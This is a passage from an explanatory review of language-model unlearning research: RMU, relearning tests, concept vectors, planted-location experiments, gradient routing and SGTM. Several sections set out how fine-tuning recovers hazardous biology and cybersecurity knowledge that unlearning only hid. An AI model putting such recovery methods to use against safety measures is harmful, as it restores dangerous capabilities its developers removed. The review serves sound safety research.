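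In the invented circuit, these settings would put a random vector in the stream at "Merkel" just before layer 8. The keys at layers 8 and 14 would no longer match, so the model would stop answering "German", but the weights at both layers would be unchanged.

The first version of the method, CUT, instead used a target vector meant to represent a novice's level of knowledge. It reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Linear probes at every layer also did only slightly better than chance, which *The WMDP Benchmark* treats as evidence that CUT doesn't just hide the knowledge. This doesn't follow, because a probe would also fail on the invented circuit, where "German" never enters the stream but two layers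 could still supply it.

RMU remains a standard point of comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, measures a new method against it on the same questions.

### The choice of layer in RMU

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, found that RMU works less well at middle and later layers. At least part of this weakness seems to come from the size of RMU's target rather than from models storing hazardous knowledge early. Vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth, so a target of length 20 is twice as long as an early vector of length 10 but only a fifth as long as a later vector of length 100. Their modified method, Adaptive RMU, works at most layers, and its main change is to scale the target to the length of the vectors that the original model produces for the forget text.

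In practice, people choose the layers by trial and error or by convention. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer and the updated layers separately. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning contest, kept the original three-layer rule for a 32-layer model. *The WMDP Benchmark* adopted that rule because updating only three layers saved memory and was enough to get the result, not because it had located the knowledge in those layers.

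The position of the loss also limits what RMU can change. The stream at layer 7 doesn't depend on the weights of layers 8 to 32, so the loss provides no gradient for them. Even if RMU were allowed to update the whole model, it would leave any copy of a fact in those layers unchanged.

### Relearning tests

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise meaning to removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the answer, 1948, if it would have produced the same weights had the true answer been 1949, apart from randomness in training. In symbols,

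I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, θ and U(θ) are the model's weights before and after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other.

Output scores can't establish whether a model has lost a fact. A model that always gives the wrong date, "1949", scores zero, but its weights still depend on the right date, and anyone who knew that it had unlearned the fact could infer the right date from what it avoids. A model that guesses gets the same score whether it has lost the date or just can't retrieve it.

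Deeb and Roger therefore designed a relearning test. They take a set of facts that give no clues about one another and make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on the correct answers to some of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining data can't teach the model the remaining answers, so if it gets them right again, the information must still have been in the weights.

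The experiments mainly tested Llama 3 8B, using the dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU topics and a filtered version of the WMDP questions. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on incorrect answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Each method was allowed to reduce accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. After retraining on 628 facts, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on the 157 held-out facts.

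That percentage slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four options scores 25%. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one scored 61.6% after retraining, the ratio would be 88%, but only about 81% of the accuracy above chance would have returned. Still, most of the knowledge had clearly survived. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the model still did well on the unlearned dates after retraining.

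Another of their experiments separated the layers that stored facts from the layers that hid them. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays it was meant to forget and was 82% on those it was meant to keep. The forgotten birthdays were still in the first half, because its weights hadn't changed during unlearning. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

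A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different layer, learning to undo the hiding for some facts might not help with the rest. Recovery also depends on how the model first learned the facts. When Llama had learned random birthdays through fine-tuning, recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Unlearning benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts may therefore overstate how thoroughly some methods would remove knowledge from the original training.

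*Beyond Data Filtering* found that knowledge steered into designated weights during training took seven times as many fine-tuning steps to recover as knowledge unlearned with RMU.

### Concept vectors

Relearning tests can show that knowledge remains in a model, but not where. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) inspected the weights directly. They decoded MLP value vectors into tokens, much as the logit lens decodes the residual stream, and looked for vectors that each encode a recognizable concept. For example, a vector that promotes "violin", "conductor" and "symphony" might encode orchestras. They found hundreds of these concept vectors in two open models and collected them in a benchmark called ConceptVectors.

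Existing unlearning methods barely changed the concept vectors and mostly stopped the models from using them. Ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. So for these concepts, the vectors were a better place to intervene.

It is less clear how many concepts have such a place, because the benchmark includes only vectors that Hong and colleagues could interpret and that strongly affect what the model writes. A single fact, such as one person's birthplace, may have no vector of its own.

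### Looking a fact up and extracting it

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that whether unlearning succeeds depends on which stage of recall it changes. They distinguish lookup, in which early MLPs add facts about a subject to the residual stream, from extraction, in which later components turn the requested fact into output. If a method disrupts only extraction, the fact still enters the stream, and the model may retrieve it by another route when the question is worded differently. Causal tracing could lead researchers to target only extraction, since it selects components by their effect on the final output.

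They tested the idea on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport and selected the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models.

Probes of this kind don't work for CounterFact, a set of more varied facts, because its answers don't fall into a few categories. Guo and colleagues instead first found the heads and MLPs that directly affected the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. They treated these as the extraction stage, then selected the MLPs that most affected the answer through those components.

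They then fine-tuned only the selected MLPs and compared the results with fine-tuning components chosen by two output-based methods, causal tracing and its faster approximation, attribution patching. The output-based methods mostly selected later MLPs in Gemma-7B, though causal tracing included some of the lookup MLPs in Gemma-2-9B. They also compared against fine-tuning random components, random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model. The lookup, output-based and random selections contained equal numbers of parameters.

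The 2024 preprint gives the following accuracies for unlearning the sport of every basketball player. Lower is better in the first two columns of figures, and higher is better in the last two.

| Components changed | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
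| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

After attribution patching was used to choose what to edit, the model could still identify the sport of most of the players in multiple-choice questions, even though the edit was completely successful on the original prompt. Changing the lookup MLPs gave the best multiple-choice result, and changing the whole model was less than 9 percentage points worse. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so the models may have learned to avoid answering "basketball" as well as losing information.

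The random selection is a poor control here because it produced hardly any unlearning, even with the original prompt. Guo and colleagues trained it with the settings they had tuned for causal tracing, and different settings might have worked better.

In another task, models were edited to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a false sport. On multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup MLPs chose the new sport more often than models with any other selection of components edited, by more than 40 percentage points. Editing the lookup MLPs also worked best on multiple-choice questions about CounterFact.

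Guo and colleagues then ran a relearning test. They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes whose facts had been edited, and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts after output-based editing, compared with about 20% after lookup editing.

Probes gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues trained them on athletes whose facts they hadn't edited and applied them to athletes whose facts they had. Probes in early layers could still identify the original sport with almost 100% accuracy after output-based edits, and they identified it least often after lookup edits. Depth partly explains this difference, since an edit at layer 20 can't affect a probe at layer 10. But the difference also supports the argument for editing early, because after a late edit, the original sport remains available to every component between those layers.

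### Random components and the limits of the sports task

The gap between 63% and 20% shows that lookup editing resists relearning better than causal tracing does, but not that it is better than choosing components at random. The preprint's appendix describes all four baselines (random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model) as "competitive" with lookup editing on the relearning test. In Gemma-2-9B, all but random components were also competitive on the probe test. The relearning result is therefore stronger evidence against output-based localization than for lookup-based localization. The multiple-choice results are better evidence for the lookup MLPs, which outperformed every baseline on that test.

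The sports task also makes relearning scores hard to interpret. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time. If the 20% is ordinary accuracy, it is below chance, so the models probably still tended to output the false sports they had learned. They could do this even if they still stored the true ones.

In a variant where every basketball player became a golfer, retraining on half of the players restored all the correct answers, whichever components the researchers had edited. This test was not valid because a model that learns that half of the players play basketball can guess that the rest do too. CounterFact avoids this problem, but retraining there recovered no more than 7% of the facts for any selection of components, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the test was too weak. Their relearning evidence therefore comes only from the edited athletes.

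The lookup region is also large, containing about 1.1 billion parameters for a task with only 16 CounterFact facts. Its MLPs must process many other subjects, so the experiments are better evidence for editing at the right stage of recall than for finding where a particular fact is stored. The abstract of the published version still presents resistance to relearning as an advantage of lookup editing, without distinguishing the random baselines.

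Narrowing the region further may not be easy. Guo and colleagues note that Hong and colleagues also tried unlearning in the MLPs that contain concept vectors, but couldn't remove the remaining traces without already knowing which vectors to target.

### Newer localized methods

Some components serve both the knowledge to forget and the abilities to keep. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish these from components that serve only one, using *CLUE*, a method presented at ICLR 2026. They find one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, and describe each as a network of "and" and "or" gates. They then use a solver to look for a set of nodes that would break the forget circuit while preserving the retain circuit.

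In the invented circuit, the answer "German" requires layer 4, layer 20, and either layer 8 or layer 14. Other people's native languages also require layers 4 and 20, so the only solution is to change both layers 8 and 14, if the circuit search has found the inactive copy at layer 14. When no solution exists, CLUE marks the nodes that both circuits need as conflict nodes. It trains these on the forget and retain sets, and trains the nodes that only the forget circuit needs on the forget set alone.

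Real circuits overlapped heavily. For Zephyr-7B, with hazardous cybersecurity as the forget set and sentiment classification as the retain set, 3.7% of nodes were forget nodes and 44.2% were conflict nodes. CLUE lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 55.5% to 26.7%, compared with 29.2% for WAGLE, an earlier method that selects individual weights. Accuracy on sentiment classification was 91% after CLUE and 77% after WAGLE. But both methods reduced average accuracy on a range of other tasks from 62% to around 38%, so CLUE mainly protected the ability in its retain set.

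CLUE changed between 55% and 58% of the parameters in its main experiments, which is a very broad location. It still did best when Chen and colleagues matched the share of changed parameters across several localization methods. They didn't compare it with a random selection of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from choosing those particular parameters.

"Localized" unlearning can also mean limiting which tokens the loss covers, rather than which weights change. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) applies its unlearning loss only to the beginning of a sensitive passage and the highest-ranked next tokens, so its results aren't evidence about which layers to change. The same unlearning procedure reliably erases some examples and leaves others intact. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues use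 circuits to predict which examples will be hard to unlearn.

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) directly compared layers chosen by causal tracing with random layers. They studied models that process images and text, fine-tuned on invented facts about people. Their method, PAVA, uses causal tracing to choose a quarter of the layers and updates only the MLPs there. It also trains the model to keep describing hair, clothing and backgrounds as before. To test the choice of layers, they left out the loss that preserves these descriptions and applied the same forgetting objective to different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows how often the model's answers still contained a correct fact.

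| Weights updated | People to forget | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| Whole language model | 60.0% | 73.5% |
| MLPs with the strongest tracing effects | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| MLPs with middling effects | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| MLPs with the weakest effects | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Random MLPs | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention near its strongest tracing effect | 74.0% | 76.5% |

All four MLP sets contained the same number of layers. The set with the strongest tracing effects gave the best balance and did better on both measures than updating the whole language model. Tracing averaged over many people seems useful for choosing layers here, although Hase and colleagues found that it couldn't predict the best layer for editing an individual fact.

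Training the random set, however, destroyed the model's ability to answer questions about anyone. The set may have included the first two layers, which PAVA always excludes, and damage there can disrupt all the later layers. Ko and colleagues ran each experiment once, with one random seed. A fairer test would use many random sets, exclude the same early layers, and adjust the training of each set until the model forgot equally well.

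Forgetting also depended on how many layers were updated. With PAVA's second loss included, updating 3 of the 28 layers left 62% of answers about the forgotten people correct. Updating 7 layers left 36% correct and updating 14 left 44%, so updating more layers didn't always increase forgetting.

Tracing four other groups of people selected the same seven layers for three of the groups and six of the seven for the fourth. Like the golden layers for editing, these layers probably reflect how the model processes people in general, rather than where it stores facts about a particular person.

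PAVA also resisted relearning better than the methods Ko and colleagues compared it with. After retraining on some of the forgotten people, accuracy on the others rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points, versus 8.7 when they applied the same forgetting objective to the whole language model. But PAVA's second loss may have contributed to the difference. The model had also learned the facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that this made recovery harder for two of the three methods they tested.

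Another experiment suggests that changing only MLPs leaves some information behind. Ko and colleagues copied weights from a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B into a version that had never learned about the invented people. Copying the MLP weights alone restored 79% of what copying both the MLP and attention weights did, and copying the attention weights alone restored 58%. These shares overlap, since they add up to more than 100%. PAVA doesn't change the attention weights.

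## Experiments in which the storage location is planted

Ordinary training leaves no record of which weights store a given fact. Boglioni and colleagues point out that treating one localization method's output as the true location is circular, because testing other methods against it only measures whether the methods agree.

The way around this is to choose the location before the model learns the fact. Training normally moves each weight a small step against its gradient. To plant a location, researchers multiply the gradient by a mask:

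new wᵢ = wᵢ − η · mᵢ · gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight wᵢ, η is the step size, and mᵢ is 1 inside the planted location and 0 everywhere else. Weights outside the location don't change, so anything new the model learns must be stored by changes inside it.

A planted location shows where a fact is stored, but not which other parts the model needs to recall it.

### Searching for planted weights

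Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested localization methods with planted locations. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which their models' older training data couldn't have covered. For each sentence, they randomly chose 1% or 0.1% of the MLP value vectors across all layers of a fresh copy of the model. They trained only those vectors until the loss fell below 0.05 per token, or a probability of about 95% for each correct token.

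Chang and colleagues then tried to find the planted vectors with five localization methods, and all five did far better than chance. The best, Hard Concrete, comes from research on network pruning. It learns a mask over all the neurons at once, keeping as few as possible while the model can still recite the sentence. When they planted a sentence in 0.1% of the vectors and let each method select 0.5%, Hard Concrete found over 80% of the planted vectors in three of four models, whereas a random selection would find 0.5% of them.

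However, the selection is five times as large as the planted set. Even if it includes 80% of the planted vectors, they make up only 16% of the selection, so editing the whole selection would mostly change vectors outside the planted set.

Chang and colleagues also applied the methods to passages that models had memorized during their original training, including quotations, code and postal addresses. They switched off the selected neurons and measured how many of each passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they switched off 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B.

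| Method | Target passage | Other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming (also from pruning) | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activation size | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random neurons | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The two pruning methods erased the target best but did the most damage to other passages. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one postal address also erased other addresses. Hard Concrete may have selected the wrong neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for many addresses. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it isn't known where the model stores these passages.

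A further test in GPT-2 XL compared switching off about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers with switching off the same number in one layer. Switching off the spread-out set erased much more of the target passage than switching off neurons in any single layer except layer 1, where it also badly damaged the other passages. If one layer had held a whole passage, switching off nearly 5% of its neurons should have been enough to erase it, provided the method picked the right ones.

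### Unlearning inside and outside the planted location

Lee and colleagues tested whether knowing the location makes unlearning work better. In their first experiment, which had no planted location, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to remove a tenth of them. Each time, they changed only 10% of the value vectors, chosen either by one of three localization methods or, for comparison, at random.

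Unlearning methods can look better or worse depending on when they stop, since more forgetting usually means more damage. Lee and colleagues therefore unlearned until the model had forgotten almost everything in the forget set, and then blended its weights with those from before unlearning:

blended weights = (1 − α) · weights before + α · weights after

Raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives a curve of forgetting against retention. The score is the area under that curve, and a higher score means a better trade-off. The measure of what a model remembers is how much of an answer it must be given before it can complete the rest.

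| Vectors changed | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Selected by activation size | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Selected by MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| Selected by WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random vectors did best in both models. They also did best on a second measure, which compares how well the models have forgotten once their general usefulness has fallen to 95% of its original level. In two of three follow-up experiments, WAGLE's area was 0.005 larger than the random vectors' area, but WAGLE did worse than they did on the second measure in all three.

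The selected vectors did seem to influence the answers more. To reach nearly complete forgetting, Lee and colleagues used a learning rate six times as high for random vectors as for those selected by activation size or WAGLE. But the selected vectors' greater influence didn't improve the trade-off.

The localization methods might simply have chosen the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge themselves:

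1. Fine-tune all the weights on the retain set. This produces the model that ideal unlearning should bring back.
2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random and train only those on the forget set.
3. Choose another 10% at random, with no overlap.
4. Run the same unlearning method on the planted vectors in one copy of the model, and on the other vectors in another copy.

The experiments compared four unlearning methods. WGA raises the loss on the forget set, especially for tokens the model predicts confidently. NPO treats the answers to be forgotten as bad examples, and DPO also trains the model to prefer "I don't know". RMU scrambles the activations at one layer. The table gives the areas, averaged over five random choices of vectors.

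| Method | Llama, planted | Llama, other | OLMo, planted | OLMo, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The two measures together gave 16 comparisons between planted and other vectors. Every p-value was above 0.3, and the planted vectors did better in 9 of the 16, about what would be expected by chance. Five runs can't exclude a small advantage, but the average areas never differed by more than 0.007. A repeat with invented phone numbers and email addresses gave 0.482 for planted vectors and 0.473 for the others, with a p-value of 0.44.

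### How the wrong weights can produce the right output

An MLP's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its activation, so changing one vector can cancel a change in another. Suppose planting a fact changed the value vector v₁ by d. On a question about that fact, v₁ has an activation of 3, so the layer's output shifts by 3d. If v₂ has an activation of 1.5 on the same question, changing v₂ by −2d cancels the shift.

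The cancellation can cause errors on other questions. If v₁ has an activation of 0 and v₂ an activation of 1, the output is now off by −2d. But with thousands of vectors to adjust, training can search for a combination that cancels the planted change on the forget set and barely changes other answers.

Lee and colleagues trained each layer's MLP output to match that of a model that had never seen the forget set. Changing vectors outside the planted location reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the planted vectors.

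They conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on changing a fixed set of weights. This is well supported if "effective" is judged by the model's answers, but not if it means removing information. When they unlearned outside the planted location, the planted vectors, which had stored the answers, did not change. Resetting the other 10% of vectors to their earlier values would therefore restore every answer.

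### Planted personal data and recovery

Boglioni and colleagues designed their testbed, LACUNA, to check whether unlearning changes the weights that store the target. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. The eligible weights exclude the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer layers.

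They then continued training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text updated all the weights, while text about a person updated only the weights for that person's group. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set. The questions covered email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences. The forget and retain questions always concerned different kinds of data, because some unlearning methods did poorly when both sets used the same kind.

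To measure how well an unlearning method targets the planted weights, they scored each weight by how much it changed, or by whether the change reversed what the weight had learned. Their precision figure is the probability that a random weight inside the forget set's location has a higher score than a random weight outside it. Random targeting gives 0.5 and perfect targeting gives 1. They calculated several versions of the score for each method and reported the most favourable.

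They tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO, a variant of NPO. They also built an "oracle" that may change only the weights planted with the forget set. It uses gradient difference, one of the methods that Deeb and Roger tested. These are the results for email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Correct tokens, forget set | Correct tokens, retain set | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
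| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 |

The oracle's precision is high by design, because it can change only the planted weights. It is probably below 1 because some of those weights didn't change. AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage, because it edited only the MLPs in layers 4 to 8, while the planted weights were spread over most of the model. But measuring precision only within the parts it could edit didn't improve its score.

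SimNPO can change weights throughout the model, so it probably scored 0.515 because it changed the planted weights and the others by similar amounts. The score doesn't mean that it missed the planted weights. Changing weights so widely would also help explain its side effects. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SimNPO reduced MMLU accuracy by 25 to 31 percentage points, depending on the kind of data. The oracle's largest loss was 1.5 points.

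Boglioni and colleagues then ran a relearning test. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on questions about other invented people, in neither the forget set nor the retain set. For each of 100 forgotten people, they made 200 attempts to extract the person's details, and counted the person as leaked if any attempt succeeded. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses in both models. SimNPO leaked some, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many.

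For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did. The larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex, despite that method's precision of 0.500. Precise targeting therefore isn't always necessary to withstand this attack. SimNPO and the oracle also tended to leave the same people's details recoverable, so some details may be harder to erase whichever method is used, though few people's details leaked after either method.

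### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from unlearning in the right place, while Boglioni and colleagues found that an oracle with access to the right place generally did best. These results are compatible because the experiments compare different things.

Lee and colleagues keep the unlearning method fixed and change only the location. Boglioni and colleagues change both, since the oracle and SimNPO train on different objectives. The oracle's advantage could therefore come from its objective, from changing only a small share of the weights, or from changing the right weights. For example, confining the update to any small set of weights might be enough to protect MMLU accuracy.

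A random control, which would apply gradient difference to an equally large set of weights outside the forget set's location, would help separate these explanations. Boglioni and colleagues report no such control, even in their appendices, so their results are only suggestive evidence that the location itself matters.

The two teams also measure success differently. If unlearning in the wrong place cancels an answer without erasing it, the model can do as well on output tests as one unlearned in the right place. Its unlearning can still be easier to reverse, because fine-tuning may disturb the cancellation and expose the intact copy. A relearning test on Lee and colleagues' models would check this, but they didn't run one.

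The planted locations also differ in what else they hold. Lee and colleagues trained every weight on the retain set before planting the forget set, so their planted vectors also help produce answers that the model should keep. In LACUNA, information about the people to keep is stored in separate weights, which the oracle never changes. The oracle therefore has an advantage that comes more from this separation than from finding the target.

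### Reserving part of every layer

Gradient masks can also serve as a way of building models whose knowledge is easier to remove. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, train a model from scratch and use masks to control which parts learn from which text. For an activation a and a mask value m, they replace a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

The stop function leaves a's value unchanged but blocks its gradient. The sum therefore still equals a, and the model makes the same prediction, but the gradient passing back through the sum is multiplied by m. Although the whole model is used to predict the text, training on it updates only the chosen part.

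In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to confine learning about the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, in layers 6 to 18 of a 20-layer model. The tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed only "California". They call this effect absorption. Once a region contains features that help with related text, the model uses them on that text too, which reduces the error and weakens the training signal to learn the same features elsewhere.

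Absorption matters because nobody can label every dangerous document. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories about forests and trees from a small model trained on children's stories. Routing followed by deletion removed more than leaving the labelled stories out of training when only some of the forest and tree stories were labelled, but when all of them were labelled, leaving them out made the model more resistant to relearning.

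They also routed 20 virology tokens, such as " virus" and " vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model was using them for much more than virology. Brief fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the general damage. After the model was retrained on two hazardous biology examples, its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on hazardous biology text and 0.03 above it on web text.

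*Beyond Data Filtering* develops a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. Its main experiment trains a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for biology. This is a location in width, spread over the model's whole depth. Three rules govern training:

| Text | During prediction | Weights that learn |
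|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | All weights active | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10% of other articles | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| The remaining 90% | All weights active | All weights |

The second rule teaches the model to manage without the reserved weights. After training, developers set those weights to zero to remove biology.

SGTM also fixes a flaw in the earlier method, which blocked the gradient at an MLP neuron's activation. This protected the weights that feed into the neuron, but not the value vector that carries its output. The gradient reaches the value vector before it is blocked, so biology text could still change that vector. SGTM calculates all the gradients as usual and then discards those for the protected weights.

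After removal, the model's loss on biology was as high as that of an ordinary model trained with about 1% of the compute. On general topics, it matched an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. In the relearning test, it took 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn biology to the ordinary model's level, seven times as many as a model treated with RMU. A model whose training data had excluded biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science also took 350 steps.

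Unlabelled text leaked little into the rest of the model. A version of the experiment with English and Spanish text tested whether SGTM could remove Spanish when a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though these are all tiny by current standards.

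Other designs reserve space for different purposes. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) assigns each repeated passage its own set of reserved neurons, so developers can remove memorized text. The same neurons must be active each time the passage appears, and the method works much worse when half of the assignments are inconsistent. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) trains a small removable module for each sensitive subject alongside a shared core, so one model can offer different users different abilities. If text on a sensitive subject also updates the core, the model becomes better at the subject, but removing the module takes away less of that ability.

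### Separating knowledge before unlearning

Researchers can use SGTM to vary entanglement, the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share representations or weights. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia text. They used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each run and ordinary training before that. They then applied ordinary unlearning methods, which had no information about where the reserved weights were, rather than deleting those weights.

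To check that the models really differed, they averaged the final layer's activations over each article and compared the resulting points for biology articles with those for articles on other topics. On all three measures, the two groups moved farther apart as the share of SGTM training increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

They then unlearned biology with WGA, RMU and WDR. WDR fine-tunes the model on the retain set while pushing its weights away from their starting values. They compared the damage to other topics once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With WGA and RMU, the most disentangled models suffered about four times less damage than the model trained without SGTM. With WDR, they suffered only about 1.3 times less, and the error ranges overlapped.

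The pattern had exceptions. With RMU, the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as the most disentangled ones. RMU also did very little damage to any of the models, so a fourfold reduction is small in absolute terms. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which are close to biology, WGA again did about a quarter as much damage to the disentangled models, but RMU showed no clear pattern.

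Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may change more than entanglement. It likely concentrates biology in the reserved weights, so the more disentangled models probably also have more localized knowledge. SGTM models can also learn biology less well, so a 0.4 rise in loss could correspond to a different amount of knowledge removed from each model. Because all six models had the same training text and unlearning methods, the experiment still shows that a model's organization can affect how hard unlearning is. It includes no relearning test, so it doesn't show whether the forgotten knowledge is harder to recover.

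The results of Lee and colleagues and of Wybitul and colleagues suggest that, for unlearning, separating the target knowledge from other knowledge may matter more than knowing its location. Lee and colleagues gave unlearning methods the exact location of knowledge that shared its weights with the retain set, and it didn't help. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiments, the methods did better on models that kept the target knowledge separate from the rest, even though they weren't told where it was.

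### Whether planted storage resembles natural storage

Some evidence suggests that planted storage is realistic enough to be useful. Chang and colleagues found that five localization methods ranked in the same order on planted sentences as on naturally memorized passages. Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to detect which weights had received masked training, and its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 0.485, only slightly better than the 0.438 expected from guessing. The models they trained with masking also kept most of their general abilities.

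Gradients are larger for some weights than for others, so a fact may normally end up in the weights that are easiest to adapt for it. But a random mask forces the fact into whichever weights the researchers picked. In LACUNA, models memorized less with 5% masks than when all their weights could learn, and masks of 1% or 2% stored too little to be usable. Chang and colleagues planted a sentence using only 0.1% of the value vectors, but each of their models had just one sentence to learn.

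Chang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Boglioni and colleagues also all planted facts in models that had already learned most of what they knew. This may matter because Deeb and Roger found that fine-tuned facts can be easier to remove. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to models in which every weight can learn. They chose to train 10% of the vectors partly because this worked about as well as training the whole model.

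Memories that form naturally probably share weights more than those in LACUNA do. LACUNA's six groups have separate weights by design, whereas Chang and colleagues found that removing one naturally memorized address damaged others. The oracle's results are therefore close to a best case for localized unlearning. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training instead.

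SGTM avoids the problem of late planting because it works from the start of training, but its strictest version makes the model learn the reserved subject badly. Even before removal, the Wikipedia model did only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. *Beyond Data Filtering* also tested a looser version, which reserved four times as many MLP neurons and let biology text update the embeddings and the MLPs' output weights. Before removal, that model matched an ordinary one trained with 70% of the compute. After removal, it still matched one trained with 12%, compared with about 1% for the strict version, so more of the biology was stored outside the reserved weights.

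## Safety measures applied at chosen layers

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Several safety measures assume that the computation behind these refusals, or behind the harmful answers they prevent, happens in certain layers. Refusal is a general behaviour, so results about single facts are only indirect evidence about it.

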